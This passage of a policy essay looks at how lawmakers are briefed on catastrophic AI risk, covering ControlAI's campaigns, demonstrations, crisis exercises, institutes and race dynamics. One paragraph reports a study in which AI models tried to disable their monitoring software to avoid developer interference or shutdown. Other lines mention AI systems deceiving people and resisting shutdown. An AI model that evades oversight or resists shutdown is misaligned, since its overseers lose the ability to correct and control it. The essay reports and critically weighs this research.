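The most detailed accounts of briefing politicians on these dangers come from ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. García Martínez and her colleagues there briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. She estimates that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. One in three agreed to support the campaign publicly.

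She found that starting with other people's authority worked better than starting with her own arguments. If she just said that AI might cause human extinction, she had to prove it to someone with no reason to trust her. So she showed legislators a 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and let them read the names of the Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who had signed it. She also brought newspaper articles and polls, because legislators pay more attention to subjects their voters care about. Her experience fits the prediction that source credibility matters, and the experiments in which officials moved towards expert opinion.

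*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* draws on 140 first briefings held by February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with only their staff. It reports that legislators were very surprised to learn that nobody programs AI systems to deceive people or resist shutdown. Their party mattered less to how they responded than whether they knew some computer science or had worked on problems that require cooperation, such as protecting the environment. One legislator interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", and the briefings now cover practical steps earlier. This gives some support to the idea that people take a danger more seriously when they can do something about it.

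Her campaign had 125 supporters by May 2026, or about 9 percent of parliamentarians in Westminster and the devolved legislatures. Of the parliamentarians it met who had not already backed it, about 48.5 percent signed its statement afterward. But a legislator could agree with the whole statement and still think extinction very unlikely. In it, the campaign says that experts consider preventing extinction a priority and that superintelligent AI would endanger national security, and calls for binding regulation, which Labour had already promised.

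There is also no comparison group, and legislators who accept an invitation are probably more open to the message than those who ignore it. García Martínez says recruiting became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters, because MPs saw colleagues they trusted taking part. Some later supporters may therefore have been following their colleagues more than weighing the evidence. She also partly credits the spread of deepfakes and the pace of AI development.

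*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares ControlAI's campaign with eight others. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year, roughly half ControlAI's rate. The assessment's writers chose the comparisons, and they disclose that they belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI. Even if ControlAI recruited unusually fast, its campaign has not yet changed the law. The government promised a bill within 18 months of the start of Friends of the Earth's climate campaign in 2005. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, and his government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

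Canada shows the same gap between concern and policy. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, reports briefing more than 135 Canadian lawmakers for ControlAI since July 2025, and more than 40 Canadian parliamentarians now support ControlAI's statement. *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada*, an account of another Canadian group, describes a growing number of politicians and officials who are sincerely concerned about superintelligence, but the subject is not yet a political priority in Ottawa.

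Legislators who say they fear AI may have risks other than catastrophe in mind. At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, one member worried that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive data, another asked about fake pornography, and a third feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill (Rep. Min's office, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026).

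### Demonstrations and crisis exercises

García Martínez jokes that a robot doing a backflip gives people a better feel for what is coming than any polished pitch. She is probably right, but the problem is that a demonstration can persuade people without being good evidence of the risk. A backflip shows that robots are agile, but it has almost no bearing on whether people will lose control of them.

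Campaigners do have more relevant things to show. García Martínez uses a short video about an experiment by Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), *Frontier models are capable of in-context scheming*. The researchers gave AI models a goal, told them to pursue it above everything else, and planted files showing that their developers were about to interfere. Some models then tried to disable the software that monitored them. The Times reported this under the headline "'Scheming' ChatGPT tried to stop itself from being shut down". The headline is accurate, but the OpenAI model tried to switch off its monitoring in only about 5 percent of runs, in a situation designed to test whether it would.

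A leader who watches one recording cannot tell how often the behaviour occurs. If a model misbehaves in 5 percent of runs, someone who runs the test 60 times has about a 95 percent chance of recording at least one example. That recording would look the same if the model misbehaved every time. An honest demonstration would therefore include the number of runs, the exact instructions and the result when the model was not pressured to misbehave. Letting the leader's own experts choose the test would be better still. American officials who distrusted Anthropic could still learn from Mythos because they could use it themselves.

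Crisis exercises have a different advantage because they require leaders to make decisions. A prime minister who rehearses an attack by runaway AI agents might discover that nobody in the room has the power to order the shutdown of the data centre they are running on. In March 2026 a group of British MPs proposed an amendment that would give a minister this power in an emergency. An exercise could show whether such a law would work, and how quickly, even if the participants don't think the emergency is likely.

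In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) suggests a related exercise on paper. The American government has for years required insurers to price imaginary terrorist attacks, and he wants it to make them price the most severe AI risks too. This would force people to spell out how a disaster might happen and what it would damage. But the price would depend on assumptions nobody can test, and the Brazilian officials gave poorly supported figures almost as much weight as good ones. Soviet planners also changed the assumptions in their nuclear exercises after the results frightened Brezhnev, and an AI company or a ministry could change them here to make the risk look larger or smaller.

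### Standing institutes and international reports

A government institute can check what companies tell a leader, as Britain's AI Security Institute did for Burnham. It can also keep testing the technology as it changes, which a visiting expert cannot do. Its director can earn a leader's trust before there is anything alarming to report, whereas Bohr met Churchill for half an hour without having earned his.

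The main objection is that an institute depends on people who may not like its findings. Companies can withhold their models, and ministers can cut its budget or close it. McNamara had the Net Evaluation Subcommittee abolished after it told him something he did not want to hear. An institute whose staff and budget grow with concern about AI also has some reason to sustain that concern. Publishing its methods and predictions would help outsiders judge whether it is exaggerating.

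Many scientists and governments share responsibility for international reports, so it is hard to accuse any single company or country of writing them for its own benefit. That makes the reports safe for politicians to quote. In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, cited the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, when he warned that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. Thatcher used the first report of the UN's climate panel in much the same way.

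Reports of this kind are slow, however, and a delay of a year or two matters more for AI than for climate science. A panel that needs broad agreement may also leave out the most worrying possibilities or the strongest reasons for doubt. Johnson's office asked whether the climate panel's authors were really scientists, so even a large international report may need someone the leader trusts to vouch for it.

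### An alarmed leader may race

All these proposals rest on the assumption that a leader who believes in the danger will try to reduce it. Szilard's letter to Roosevelt gives reason to doubt that. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* traces the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, to his fear that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was far from having a bomb, but the project continued. Szilard organised a petition against using the weapon on Japan without first offering surrender terms, but it never reached Truman.

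Szilard's part in starting the race is easy to exaggerate. *New report* (2015), from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of AI, introduces Katja Grace's study of whether he was really an example of someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. She concluded that he did alert Roosevelt, but that the committee Roosevelt set up does not seem to have caused the much larger effort later. However, the officials who urged that effort on Roosevelt in 1941 were also motivated by fear of a German bomb.

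Stalin is a clearer example. He already had a small bomb project when the United States destroyed Hiroshima, which showed convincingly that the bomb worked. Two weeks later he put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme.

Fear also led to a serious attempt at restraint. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control the dangerous parts of atomic energy and the Americans would eventually give up their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the plan for lessons about later technologies in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, and found that radical proposals can win wide support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that the support may be weak or cynical. The Soviet Union did not want inspectors on its territory while only the Americans had bombs, and the Americans would not give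 theirs up first. By the end of 1946 the plan had effectively failed. Both governments already accepted that the weapon was terrible, so more alarm would not have settled their disagreement.

An alarmed leader's decision to race probably depends on what she fears. If she fears what a rival could do with AI, she has a reason to get it first. The American officials who worried about Mythos also used it to search for weaknesses in Chinese and Russian networks. If she fears that nobody can control AI, winning is less attractive, because her own country's system could cause the disaster. Leaders did not face this problem with the atomic bomb, which did not threaten to act against the government that built it.

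Even a leader with the second fear may decide to race. Suppose she thinks a hurried project has a 20 percent chance of ending in a loss of control, whoever runs it, and a careful one has a 5 percent chance. If she slows down alone and her rival finishes first with a hurried project, the risk is still 20 percent, and she has also lost the race. She can reduce it to 5 percent only if both sides slow down and each can check that the other has. An adviser who persuades her of the danger without offering a way to arrange and verify a joint slowdown may therefore make the race faster.

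Some campaigners want a plan ready for when fear makes politicians willing to act. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) suggests preparing an ambitious law for use after a large enough "warning shot", and compares it to the Patriot Act. Congress passed that act six weeks after 11 September 2001, during the kind of brief political opening Kingdon describes. It also shows how little time legislators may spend on the details, and critics have argued ever since that it gave the government too much power to watch its own citizens.

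### Leaders who may be right to stay calm

A leader who is unmoved by warnings about AI may have judged the evidence correctly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is more like electricity and the internet than like a new and potentially superintelligent species. They expected it to change society greatly, but over decades, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new technology.

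They still hold much of this view after a year of rapid progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If much of AI research is open-ended, the feedback loop that worries Britain's AI Security Institute may be slower than the institute's measurements suggest.

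Their argument is more convincing about the speed of economic and social change than about accidents. Hospitals may take years to learn to use AI well, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to be adopted by anyone first. Kapoor and his colleagues partly accept this, since they want governments to do much more to make society resilient to AI's harms. A leader who agrees with them would strengthen hospitals, banks and power grids, even without believing that AI might take over.

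Leaders have also been wrong to take an alarm at face value, as Ford's vaccination campaign shows. So we can't tell whether a leader is closed-minded just because she hasn't changed her mind about AI. A better test is whether she holds claims she likes to the same standard. A president who wants proof before he believes we could lose control of AI, but accepts forecasts of enormous economic growth or of China winning the AI race on much weaker evidence, is probably not being cautious. A president may well be cautious if he doubts all three claims and can say which test result would change his mind.
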